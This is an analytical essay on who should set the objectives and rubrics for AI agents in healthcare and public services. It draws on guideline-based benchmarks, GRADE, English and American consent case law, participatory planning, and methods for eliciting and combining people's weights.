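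Guidelines have different weaknesses. Panels take years to write them and keep the decision trees simple enough for people to follow. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case of the 87-year-old woman to OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites authoritative documents, it recommended more furosemide and two more types of drug. It described this as guideline-directed treatment and advised counselling her on taking her medicines, but it missed the side effect and did not try to reduce the number of pills. The researchers chose this single published case to expose a flaw, so it shows that guideline-based answers can fail, but not how often. Under American law, following a guideline may also protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, while departing from one is not in itself malpractice, so an agent that learns to follow guidelines may learn what is easiest to defend.

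Few current tests use real outcomes. Of 789 studies that nominally tested language models on treatment planning or recommendations, 702 used guidelines or human opinion to judge correctness. Of the 180 that Kaul and Khurshid classed as reusable benchmarks focused on treatment, 16 used real outcomes. A model classified the studies from their titles and abstracts, and the researchers then checked the results.

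More outcome data would help to correct the experts' scores in the earlier example of two care plans, such as the 9 for reducing risk, but it would not supply the weights. Kaul and Khurshid's examples of outcomes are discharge from hospital, relief of symptoms and death, and a treatment can improve one while worsening another. They mention quality-adjusted life years as a way to combine results. That measure multiplies each year of life by a number for its quality, so a year at 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a year in full health. The 0.7 has to come from somebody's view of how bad the condition is. The researchers accept that people remain the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics, but people should also be the final judges of the choice between a longer life and an easier one.

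Even a trial with real patients requires such choices. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without help from a language model. The main outcome was a composite of treatment failures within 14 days, and experts decided which events qualified. The trial provides much better evidence of benefit than a rubric score does. Still, someone chose which failures to combine and decided that two weeks was long enough, and a patient might have cared more about the cost of the medicine or the time she lost from work.

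### Criteria tied to graded evidence

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) want to keep rubrics but base them on graded evidence. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, they argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks building in regional biases and the habits of individual clinicians. They are especially concerned about African settings, where HealthBench's coverage of neglected tropical diseases is thin and its criteria may not match local guidelines. They propose rewards that link each criterion to a specific version of a guideline, give more weight to stronger evidence, allow exceptions for local context and eventually use feedback from outcomes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes this as a proposal only, because it came with no evaluation.

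Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, built a working version for lung cancer. They object that people write and weight HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for putting one above another. Their system starts from an American lung-cancer guideline and collects three layers of references. For each question, an agent specifies the type of patient, the treatment, the alternative and the relevant outcomes. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and weaker studies. It rates the certainty of the evidence using GRADE, a widely used method for assessing medical evidence and making recommendations. It then turns its conclusions into criteria. The system produced 1,691 criteria for 92 questions.

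Each positive criterion is a must-have, a should-have or a nice-to-have. Penalties for the negative criteria rise with the severity of the error, and a critical error reduces the whole score to zero. The automated grading agreed with the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time. An outsider can trace each criterion to its source, which is an improvement on a physician's unexplained choice.

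The agent lists the relevant outcomes itself, though, and the procedure has no step for finding out which ones patients care about. One of the examples of a critical error is "discontinuing life-sustaining therapy". That would usually be a terrible mistake, but some people with advanced lung cancer decide to stop treatment. If the grader applied this example literally, an answer that helped such a person carry out her decision would score zero. Evidence on survival can't determine whether her choice is an error.

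A subtler problem is that giving more weight to better evidence can confuse the certainty of an effect with its importance. In the care plan example, plan B won with weights of 0.3 for risk, 0.4 for function and 0.3 for lightness of burden. Suppose a developer keeps the full weight for risk, which large trials have measured, but multiplies the other two weights by 0.3 because few trials have measured them. Plan A then wins by 3.48 to 3.36, although nobody's priorities have changed. Mutisya and colleagues may have a better formula in mind, but any version would need to avoid giving patients' concerns less weight simply because researchers have studied them less.

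A model trained with guideline-based rewards can also learn a guideline without learning to apply it well. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether statements based on Brazil's official guidelines are true. The model earns 1 for a correct verdict with at least 50 words of reasoning and 0 otherwise. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) suggests why such training may not be enough. Ten models scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on guideline knowledge but only 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios from real laboratory cases, where they had to apply the evidence to a particular patient.

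### Whose values a guideline assumes

GRADE separates evidence from values. A guideline panel rates its certainty about each effect of a treatment from very low to high. To recommend the treatment, the panel must also decide whether the benefits are worth the harms, which depends on how much people value each outcome. Under GRADE's guidance, panels should therefore state which values they assumed and whose they were.

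An invented example shows why. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, a blood thinner prevents 20 strokes and causes 30 serious bleeds. If a stroke is w times as bad as a bleed, the drug does more good than harm when

20w > 30, or w > 1.5.

A panel that sets w at 3 will recommend the drug. A patient who has already had a frightening bleed might set w at 1.2 and reasonably refuse. Larger trials would make the estimates of 20 and 30 more precise, but the panel and the patient would still disagree about w.

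Panels can include patients or use research on what patients value, so the panel's w need not be the doctors' own. In other cases, the members' specialty or income may influence w. Either way, a developer who copies a recommendation and its evidence rating into a rubric, but leaves out the statement of values, applies the panel's w to everyone.

GRADE also provides a way to limit this problem. A panel makes a strong recommendation when it expects nearly all informed patients to want the treatment, so rewarding an agent for recommending it will usually suit them. The panel makes a conditional recommendation when it expects informed patients to make different choices, so a rubric based on one should give points for explaining the 20 strokes and the 30 bleeds and asking the patient which she most wants to avoid, rather than for naming the drug.

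## The case for objectives written by the people affected

A doctor's training doesn't teach her how many bleeds someone else would accept to avoid one stroke. People who want patients, callers and residents to write the objective argue from this that expertise about what an action will do gives no authority over what is worth doing.

### Who lives with the result

If a cardiologist gives too much weight to reducing risk, her patient may feel dizzy for ten years, while the cardiologist feels nothing. The stronger argument for letting the patient decide is that those years belong to her, so she is entitled to choose how to spend them even if she chooses badly. A weaker argument is that people tend to take more care when they will suffer from the mistakes, but plenty of people are careless with their own health.

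People also learn things by living with a condition or in a place. In the earlier example of two care plans, experts gave plan A 2 out of 10 for lightness of burden. Someone who has followed a similar plan can say whether 2 is right, and may name a burden that no expert listed, such as the bus journey to the clinic. A resident may know that a proposed crossing floods every winter. This knowledge is a reason to let affected people write criteria as well as set the points. However, a newly diagnosed patient has a strong claim to decide but doesn't yet have the experience, so a developer would also need people who have had the condition for longer.

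Experience can also lower what people ask for. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has come to want less because she could not get more. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* examines such preferences. A patient who has always waited months for appointments may give speed little weight and may not complain about the delay. An agent trained on her priorities would then help to keep her waiting.

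When a man who uses a wheelchair calls his life good, he may have adapted by lowering his expectations, or he may know something about that life that his doctor doesn't. The two can look the same from outside. If professionals could overrule him whenever he seemed too contented, they would correct for his lowered expectations but also ignore what he had learned. It would be better to ask people to choose between outcomes that include services they have never had. This helps when scarcity has limited what they can imagine, but it helps less when they have come to believe that they deserve little.

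### From Bolam to Montgomery

Courts have already had to decide whose judgement sets the standard for what doctors must tell patients before treatment. The English starting point is the Queen's Bench Division's *Bolam Versus Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, who had depression, was given electro-convulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions dislocated both his hips and fractured his pelvis. Nobody had warned him about the risk of fractures, which his consultant put at 1 in 10,000. The doctors who gave evidence disagreed about whether to warn patients. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. He also pointed out that nobody at the trial had asked Bolam whether a warning would have changed his mind.

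The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took a different approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A surgeon had operated on the back of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist, without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. The cause remained in dispute. The surgeon testified that mentioning the risk was not good practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

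The judges doubted that doctors had any real shared custom about what to disclose, and thought that tying the duty to custom would leave the decision to doctors alone. They held that a risk is material, and that the doctor should normally disclose it, when a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. Courts would still need medical experts to identify the risks, but not to judge whether a risk would matter to a patient.

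British courts took longer to change. In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), Lord Scarman argued in the House of Lords that professional opinion was relevant to the duty to warn but should not settle it alone. The majority kept the Bolam test with some qualifications. Thirty years later, the UK Supreme Court largely adopted Lord Scarman's view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

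Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. Diabetic mothers had a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk, although Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan explained in court that a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that if she told diabetic women about the risk they would all ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulder stuck, and he went short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy and a damaged arm, injuries that a caesarean would have prevented.

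The Scottish courts applied the professional test. Some expert witnesses supported McLellan's silence, so Montgomery lost. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, ruling that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would.

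The courts reached different results partly because they looked at different outcomes. The Scottish judges focused on the risk of grave injury to the baby, which was about 1 in 500 for nerve damage to the arm and lower for brain damage. The Supreme Court also considered what the mother might go through. Shoulder dystocia is itself an emergency, and 11% of cases involve a haemorrhage, which puts a diabetic mother's risk of both at about 1%. The medical figures were undisputed, but the judges differed over which ones mattered. A rubric's author makes the same kind of choice when deciding which outcomes get a criterion.

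The Supreme Court justices also argued that medical learning does not determine how much a doctor chooses to tell a patient, so a professional test can approve differences that reflect only how much respect each doctor thinks patients deserve. The same reasoning applies to rubrics, because physicians who write a criterion on disclosure may be recording their attitudes to patients.

Lay people are often misinformed, and an agent rewarded for agreeing with a false belief could do serious harm. But McLellan's evidence also complicates this objection, because it shows that professionals who control information can cause the ignorance that is supposed to justify their control. Montgomery did not know the risk because her doctor had kept it from her, expecting that she would act on it.

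The court's remedy was to inform the patient and leave the choice to her. A developer could likewise give people the relevant figures before asking how much weight they give each criterion, and let experts correct factual errors in the criteria. Trials would need to test how far information changes people's choices. Some factual errors will look like values. A resident who gives a crossing no weight may not care about safety, or may wrongly believe that crossings cause accidents, so the developer has to ask her why.

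### What stayed with the profession

After *Montgomery*, doctors still say what the risks are and how large they are. They need not consult a patient who is unconscious and needs urgent treatment, or discuss risks with one who makes it clear she would rather not. They may also withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, but not merely to stop her making a choice they think unwise. Lady Hale, one of the justices, added that a patient cannot force a doctor to offer treatment the doctor considers futile or inappropriate.

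The UK Supreme Court drew the boundary more precisely in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The day after he left hospital, he had a cardiac arrest and died. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs, which some doctors would have prescribed.

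The justices ruled against the family, holding that the Bolam test still governs which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. They gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers four reasonable. If a responsible body of doctors supports that shortlist, she must explain all four but may leave out the other six, even if other responsible doctors would consider them reasonable.

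The family's lawyers had argued that a judgement about which treatments are suitable can contain values the patient does not share, so a doctor who controls the list of options restricts the patient's choice. The UK Supreme Court replied that a wider duty would make doctors describe treatments they thought inappropriate, would overload patients with information and would leave the law uncertain. The court's reply is persuasive when a treatment is dangerous for the patient, but less so when other competent doctors would offer it, because the patient's options then depend on which doctor she sees.

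The shortlist matters even more for an agent, because the weights only affect which of the remaining options it chooses. If the least tiring treatment is one of the six left out, a patient cannot bring it back by giving more weight to a light treatment burden.

The precedent therefore does not give patients full authorship. It supports judging disclosure from the patient's point of view and letting her make the final choice among the listed treatments. But judges, not patients, decide what a reasonable patient would want to know. The precedent also deals only with what doctors must tell people, whereas a rubric covers much else.

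### One criterion under the two tests

Suppose an agent is explaining an operation on the thyroid, a gland in the neck, and that the operation leaves 1% of patients permanently hoarse. The agent loses 8 points under the rubric if it wrongly leaves this risk out. Suppose also that six of ten surgeons would mention the risk and four would not, and that a court would accept those four as a responsible body.

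| | Bolam test | Montgomery test |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader asks | Would a responsible body of surgeons accept the omission? | Would a reasonable patient in this position, or this particular patient, be likely to attach significance to the risk? |
| Evidence the grader needs | What surgeons consider proper | What matters to patients, and what this patient has said |
| Result if the patient has said nothing about her voice | No points lost | Depends on how patients see the risk |
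| Result if she has said that she sings for a living | No points lost, unless surgeons would make an exception for singers | 8 points lost |

A developer who followed the majority of surgeons would penalise the omission in both cases. That is stricter than Bolam, but surgeons would still decide what patients should hear. To apply the Montgomery test, the developer would have to ask people facing the operation whether they would want to know. Because the test also covers what matters to the particular patient, the developer has a reason to award the agent points for asking what she uses her voice for. Otherwise the agent may never learn that she sings.

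### Planning with and for residents

Town planners have had a similar argument about whose aims their plans should serve. According to the Encyclopedia of Urban Studies (2010), American planners in the late 1950s and early 1960s had to ask who spoke for the poor and disenfranchised. Planners Network's *Advocacy and Community Planning* (2007) describes a profession that justified clearing "slums" and claimed technical superiority over the communities that protested.

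The planner and lawyer Paul Davidoff (1965) argued in *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* that planners should act as advocates, as lawyers do, and help different groups put forward their own plans. Officials and residents could then compare several plans that were open about their aims, instead of receiving a single plan that its makers presented as objective. Communities would still have expert help, but the expert would argue for their aims. The equivalent for a planning agent would be several rubrics, each written by one group with a specialist's help.

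The comparison with lawyers is limited because legal advocacy differs from democratic politics, as Marris (1994) discusses in *Advocacy Planning as a Bridge Between the Professional and the Political*. A judge decides between two sides by applying existing law, but no comparable law sets how many parking spaces a safer crossing is worth, so somebody with political authority has to choose between rival rubrics.

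Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American housing department on citizen participation, asked how much power residents had over such choices. Her 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranks eight levels of participation by that power. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are participation in name only. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear and be heard without assurance that their views will count. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give them a growing share of the decision.

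The ladder is a useful check on claims that patients or residents "helped to design" an objective. A developer who shows patients a finished rubric is informing them, and one who surveys them is consulting them. Giving patients two seats on a panel of twelve may be placation. Requiring both patients and physicians to agree to the rubric is partnership, and giving patients the final say on the weights is delegated power. PanCanBench took its criteria from oncology fellows and did not consult patients when its rubric was written.

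A higher rung is not always better, because residents who control a street plan may keep their parking at the expense of people who only pass through. Supporters of objectives written by the people affected can answer that those passing through are affected too and should help write the objective. That is right in principle, but nobody knows yet who will call an ambulance next year, so those people cannot be invited to a meeting.

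The law of consent is little help here. Montgomery's decision carried risks for her baby as well as herself, and Lady Hale accepted that a mother may take such risks, but the decision concerned the mother's own body. Residents have no comparable claim over a street, nor do callers over an ambulance.

### Who speaks for a community

Even people affected by the same decision can want different things, and an average can hide this. Suppose three groups score two street layouts out of 10. Residents, shopkeepers and blind pedestrians give the first layout 9, 8 and 1, and the second 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6.0 to 5.7, although blind pedestrians find it almost unusable. Separate rubrics, like those Davidoff's proposal suggests, would keep the score of 1 visible. Someone would still have to decide whether such a low score from one group should rule out the layout.

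An organisation asked to speak for everyone will have the same disagreements among its own members. Its most active members may be less ill or have more free time than the rest, and the people who attend public meetings may be just as untypical. Patients and carers can also disagree with each other. Suppose the person who asked the cancer help line about a relative stopping treatment wanted the relative to live as long as possible, while the relative wanted to go home. A criterion written on behalf of "patients and carers" would have to favour one of them.

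## The case for expert limits with community weights

A developer could consult both experts and the people affected, asking each group only for what it knows best. Experts would measure the results of each action and set limits on harm, and the affected people would decide how much each result counts within those limits. An objective made this way is called a hybrid objective.

British consent law already divides decisions in much this way. Doctors list the reasonable treatments, and the patient chooses. An agent's objective has to be more exact, with numbers for how much harm is too much and how much one benefit counts against another.

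### The objective as a constrained problem

The developer looks for a policy, meaning a rule by which the agent chooses its actions, that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ (w₁r₁ₜ + w₂r₂ₜ + w₃r₃ₜ + …) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ hⱼₜ ] ≤ Hⱼ for every harm j.

Here r₁ₜ is the score on the first goal at step t, w₁ is the weight on that goal, and γ is the discount factor. The amount of harm j at step t is hⱼₜ, and Hⱼ is the ceiling on that harm. Σ adds up the values across steps, and E is the expected value, the average over all the ways events might turn out.

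In an ambulance control room, the goals might be quick arrival and clear advice while the caller waits. The harm might be the number of cardiac arrest patients who wait longer than eight minutes. Experts would estimate these quantities and set the ceiling on harm, while callers and residents would set the weights on the goals. Engineers usually choose the discount factor, but it also expresses a value, so by the hybrid's reasoning the people affected should choose it.

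A ceiling on expected harm limits only the average. An agent could keep late arrivals below five in every thousand calls and still leave most of them in one remote village. To prevent this, experts would need to set a separate ceiling for each area or a limit on each decision.

### Hard limits, strict priority and blends

A hard limit excludes every option that breaks it. In the earlier example of two care plans, plan A scored 9, 5 and 2 for reducing risk, preserving function and lightness of burden, and plan B scored 6, 7 and 8. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which we can now treat as the patients' own, plan B won by 7.0 to 5.3. If experts require a score of at least 7 for reducing risk, they exclude plan B however patients weight the three goals.

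Patients regain some influence when more than one plan meets the requirement, and that influence can grow with the number of acceptable plans. Suppose a third plan, C, scores 7, 7 and 6. C beats A by 6.7 to 5.3 under the patients' weights, but with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A would win by 7.5 to 6.9.

Another option is strict priority, in which the experts' goal comes first and the community's weights only break ties. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) designed such a system for kidney exchanges. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can swap donors with each other, and an algorithm decides which swaps take place. Their version first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total of public weights among those that achieve this number. A swap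 that helps three patients therefore always beats one that helps two, however highly the public ranks those two. The researchers kept to this rule because their survey never asked people to compare different numbers of patients.

The weights came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, not from patients, donors or surgeons. The researchers asked 100 workers which features of a patient a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 in favour and 10 against, although the survey had mentioned it as an example. Next came behaviour that affects health, then general health. A further 289 workers then chose between invented patients who differed on these three features. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94.0% of the comparisons. A 70-year-old who had five drinks a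 day before diagnosis and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

In simulations, the public weights left the overall share of matched pairs at about 62% but changed which pairs were matched. The algorithm matched patients with the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. The experts' goal protected the number of transplants but not any individual's chance of getting one. Protecting older patients or heavy drinkers would require another limit, such as a minimum chance of a match for every group. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange.

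Strict priority leaves room for the public here because transplants come in whole numbers, so ties are common. Ties are rare when experts score a goal on a fine scale. If reducing risk had strict priority in the care plan example, plan A would win by 9 to 6 whatever weights patients chose. A developer could also use the weights to choose between nearly tied options, which would mean achieving somewhat less of the experts' goal. The loss may be small. *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (2017) describes matchings chosen by weight that still achieve at least 99% of the maximum number of transplants.

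The simplest form is a blend, which adds the experts' score to the community's. If the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the experts' and each score counts for half, plan B wins by 6.7 to 6.4. Plan A wins if the experts' score counts for more than about 61%. A blend uses everyone's views in every decision, but it guarantees neither side a minimum score, because a large enough gain in one score can make up for any loss in the other.

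Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, trained an agent with a blend of this kind. The agent helps non-programmers specify a website by asking them to choose between or rank options. Users can also reply that they don't care, and the user's part of the reward falls as the share of these replies rises. The expert's part measures how well the answers and the finished specification match the website the user had in mind. On average, specifications met 52.7% of the requirements before this training, 53.6% after training on the user's part alone and 55.9% after training on both parts.

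No real user or expert took part in that training; one language model played the users and another judged the specifications. For a separate test of the questioning method, the researchers hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases. The "expert" had an unusually modest role, since it judged only whether the specification matched the user's own intention. It measured this match without adding priorities of its own, which is close to the role a hybrid objective gives experts. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method is not intended for safety-critical fields.

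### Getting weights from questions

Professionals can also have difficulty stating weights as numbers. *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* points out that physicians may not be expert at turning their judgements about possible matches into weights.

Swing weighting is one way to help patients set weights. The interviewer asks a patient to imagine a plan with the worst available score on every goal, then asks which score she would first raise to the best available. In the choice between plans A and B, the scores could rise from 6 to 9 for risk, from 5 to 7 for function and from 2 to 8 for lightness of burden. Suppose she picks the improvement in burden first and gives it 100 points, then gives 50 to risk and 44 to function. Dividing these points by the rise in each score gives about 17 for burden, 17 for risk and 22 for function. Scaled to add up to 1, these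 become weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

The division matters because people often answer a general question, such as "How important is your daily function?", without knowing how much of it is at stake. This patient values a point of function more than a point of anything else, but the plans differ so much in burden that burden affects her choice more.

Pairwise comparison asks for less. People choose between two options at a time, and a statistical model turns the choices into scores. Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people choose option i over option j is

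P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the scores of the two options. In their worked example, 63 of 100 people choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c and 58 choose b over c. The scores that fit best are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

These scores reflect how many people agree, not how strongly they feel. If everyone slightly preferred a morning appointment to an afternoon one, the model would score the morning far higher. The kidney survey's scores of 1.00 for the favourite profile and 0.24 for the next therefore don't mean that the public values one life four times as much as the other. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, the simulated results barely changed. This is reassuring for a system that uses the weights only to break ties, but less so for one that trades goals against each other, since the care plans show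 that the size of a weight can reverse a decision.

In adaptive questioning, each question depends on the earlier answers. Shi and Knox choose the question that will rule out about half of the remaining possible weights, whichever way the person answers. They present the theory and assume that the person will answer consistently.

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, aim at a good recommendation instead of precise weights. The computer keeps a set U of all the weights that fit the answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. It then recommends the option x with the best guaranteed score:

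choose x to maximise the lowest value of u·x over all u in U

where u·x is the sum of the option's scores multiplied by the weights u. It picks questions that should raise this guarantee as much as possible, even if the answers turn out to be unhelpful.

The two care plans show why this can reduce the number of questions needed. With function and burden weighted equally, the choice between the plans depended on whether risk had more than 57% of the weight. A question that separates a weight of 20% from one of 30% would make the estimate more precise without changing the recommendation, so it is better to ask one that shows whether the patient's weight on risk is above or below 57%.

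Vayanos and colleagues applied the method to housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where the existing policy steers people who score higher on a vulnerability survey towards more support. They used the records of 22,165 people to estimate how 25 alternative policies would perform on 17 measures, including the share of people still housed after a year, the results for each racial group, and how easy the policy was to understand. They had discussed the problem with officials at the city's homeless services authority, but tested the questions on 50 simulated sets of preferences. After seven questions, the method consistently found the best policy for simulated people who answered without errors, and one ranked sixth or better for those who made errors. The researchers left putting the questions to officials for later work, and did not mention asking homeless people.

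Real people answered the same kind of question in a study of how to allocate critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) used British data to simulate 25 policies that allocated beds by age and time spent waiting. Participants saw how many years of life each policy would save and how people in six age groups would fare. Each person answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, then chose between two policies the computer recommended, one based on each set of answers.

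Of the 155 people who had a preference at the end, 94 preferred the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. This is decent evidence that adaptive questions work better, but weak evidence about what patients want, because the 193 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, mostly young and white, whom the researchers asked to imagine being health professionals. About half reported that they actually worked in health care. Two thirds of the participants gave a unique series of answers, which suggests that a single set of weights would suit few of them, though some of this variety could come from careless answering.

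Researchers can also assume a priority instead of asking people for theirs. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) uses records of 2,317 people eligible for a housing programme in a large American county. It sets the value of housing someone equal to that person's predicted risk of homelessness. This assumption is reasonable for testing a method, since the programme already ranks people by this risk, but it doesn't show whether applicants would agree that those at highest risk should always come first.

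### Getting rewards from written requests

People can also describe their priorities in ordinary words and have a language model write the reward. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*. They worked with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone women to keep them listening, but there are too few workers to call everyone. The researchers report that earlier algorithms for choosing whom to call had reduced the loss of listeners by about 30% in real use, but those algorithms had a fixed objective.

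In the new system, someone types a request to give priority to a group. The language model receives the request and a list of the women's known features, such as age, income and education, and writes several possible rewards as code. One reward might give 10 points for each young woman with a certain level of schooling who keeps listening, and 1 point for other young women. A simulation then works out which women would receive calls under each reward and which groups would benefit. The model compares these results with the request, picks the best reward and uses it as the starting point for another round.

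The number of health workers sets a hard limit on calls. The algorithm enforces this limit by subtracting an amount, λ, from the reward for every call. Calling a woman is then worthwhile only if the call is expected to improve later rewards by more than λ. If λ is too low, the algorithm will plan more calls than the staff can make, so it adjusts λ until the calls fit the limit. Economists call λ a shadow price. It measures how much more the programme could achieve with room for one more call.

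Behari and colleagues tested the system in simulation and measured how well the rewards matched the requests. The typed request is the only human input, so the women have a say only if the person who writes it has asked them. The approach could still make participation easier. A health worker who learns that women in one district share a phone could ask for a change without knowing how to program, provided the data show which women share one.

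A request that names two groups is harder to satisfy. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that the earlier system sometimes helped one group a great deal and the other very little. It sometimes chose a reward when another candidate would have been better for both groups. As a side effect, a request to favour people on low incomes reduced the benefits to highly educated people, whom the request did not mention.

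Their successor to the system uses the language model only to write the candidate rewards. A separate program scores each candidate on every clause of the request and combines the scores using a rule that the user selects. The user can add a clause to keep the benefits evenly spread across education levels. Verma and colleagues describe the clauses as voters, but a clause from one manager counts as much as one that a thousand mothers agreed on.

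### Combining different people's priorities

The choice of rule can decide the result. In the earlier example of two street layouts, residents, shopkeepers and blind pedestrians scored the first layout 9, 8 and 1, and the second 6, 6 and 5.

| Rule | First layout | Second layout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 5.7 | First |
| Median | 8 | 6 | First |
| Nash product: multiply the scores | 72 | 180 | Second |
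| Worst-off group: take the lowest score | 1 | 5 | Second |

The mean hides the blind pedestrians' low score and also rewards exaggeration, since a group that gives its favourite 10 and everything else 0 has more effect than one that answers honestly. The median resists exaggeration, but it does so by ignoring how bad the worst score is. If the blind pedestrians lowered their score for the first layout to 0, the median would still be 8.

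With the Nash product, a group gains nothing by doubling all its scores, because that doubles the product for both layouts. Low scores have a strong effect, and a single 0 rules out a layout unless every other layout has a 0 as well. The worst-off rule best protects the group with the lowest score, but it can sacrifice a great deal for other groups to gain a little for that one. It ranks three scores of 5.1 above scores of 10, 10 and 5.

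The mean, the Nash product and the worst-off rule belong to one family, which Verma and colleagues write as

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p is a number no greater than 1. Setting p to 1 gives the mean. As p approaches 0 the formula ranks options in the same way as the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The choice of p therefore expresses how much extra concern to show for whoever does worst.

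A developer could also combine the weights before scoring any option. Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores, but median weights may not add up to 1. Suppose three patients divide their weight between risk, function and burden as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1; 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2; and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The median for every goal is 0.2. Scaling these medians to add up to 1 gives equal weights, although each patient cares far more about one goal than the others.

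In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) compare several such rules on two real datasets. One concerns loans, with separate rewards for the bank, the applicant and the regulator. The other comes from an experiment with home visits to infants, with rewards for a health-care provider, a policy maker and a parent. The compromise rules generally did better on measures such as fairness than a system designed only to predict outcomes accurately. But the researchers wrote all the rewards themselves from rules of thumb, with some random variation, and did not ask any applicants or parents. The experiments are therefore useful for checking how the method handles conflicts between imagined interests, but they provide little evidence of what the real groups would accept.

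Their system also chooses between the compromise rules automatically. It scores each rule on several measures, such as accuracy, fairness and profit, and adds up the scores using weights the user supplies. Somebody still has to decide how much fairness counts against profit, so choosing the rule raises the same question of whose weights to use.

### The price of a limit

The calculation that set the charge for a health worker's call can also put a price on a safety limit. Return to plans A and B, and suppose that the floor of 7 for reducing risk applies to the average patient, so the agent may give different plans to different patients. If a share p of them receives plan A, the average risk score is

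9p + 6(1 − p)

which reaches 7 when p is one third. By the patients' weights, the average value of their care is then (1/3 × 5.3) + (2/3 × 7.0), or about 6.43. Without the floor it would be 7.0.

Raising the floor from 7 to 8 would move another third of the patients to plan A and lower the value by another 0.57. The shadow price of the floor is therefore

(7.0 − 5.3) / (9 − 6) ≈ 0.57 per point.

The floor has the same effect as raising the weight on risk by this amount, from 0.3 to about 0.87, while leaving the other two weights unchanged. Under those weights both plans score about 10.4, so a mixture of the two is as good as either plan alone.

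Critics of the hybrid can use this result to argue that a limit is a hidden weight. Experts who set the floor at 7 nearly triple the weight on risk, though they may appear only to be protecting patients. Patients can't undo this by changing their answers. If they lower their weight on risk to 0.2 and raise their weight on function to 0.5, the shadow price rises to about 0.73 and their care stays the same, with one third of them still receiving plan A.

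Defenders of the hybrid can reply that a developer can publish the floor of 7 along with the loss it causes, 0.57 per point. A patients' group could then argue that the floor is too high, and the experts would have to name the harm that justifies it. Patients would find it much harder to challenge a rubric in which a physician gave one criterion 8 points and another 3 without recording why. Publishing the losses also shows which limits are worth disputing. A floor of 5 would cause no loss, because both plans already meet it.

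The value lost per point of the floor is less useful to know when every patient must meet the floor separately. Any floor above 6 and up to 9 then excludes plan B, and each patient loses the same 1.7 points of value. Here the developer should publish the full 1.7-point loss, since lowering the floor slightly might change nothing.

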